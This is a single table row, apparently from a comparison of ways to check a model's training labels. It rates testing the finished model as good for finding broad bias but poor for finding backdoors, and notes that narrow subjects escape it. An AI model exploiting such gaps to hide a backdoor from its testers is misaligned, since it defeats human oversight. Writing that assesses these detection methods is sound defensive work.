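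| Testing the finished model | Value of the labels to a buyer | Good for broad bias, poor for backdoors | Computing costs; narrow subjects escape |
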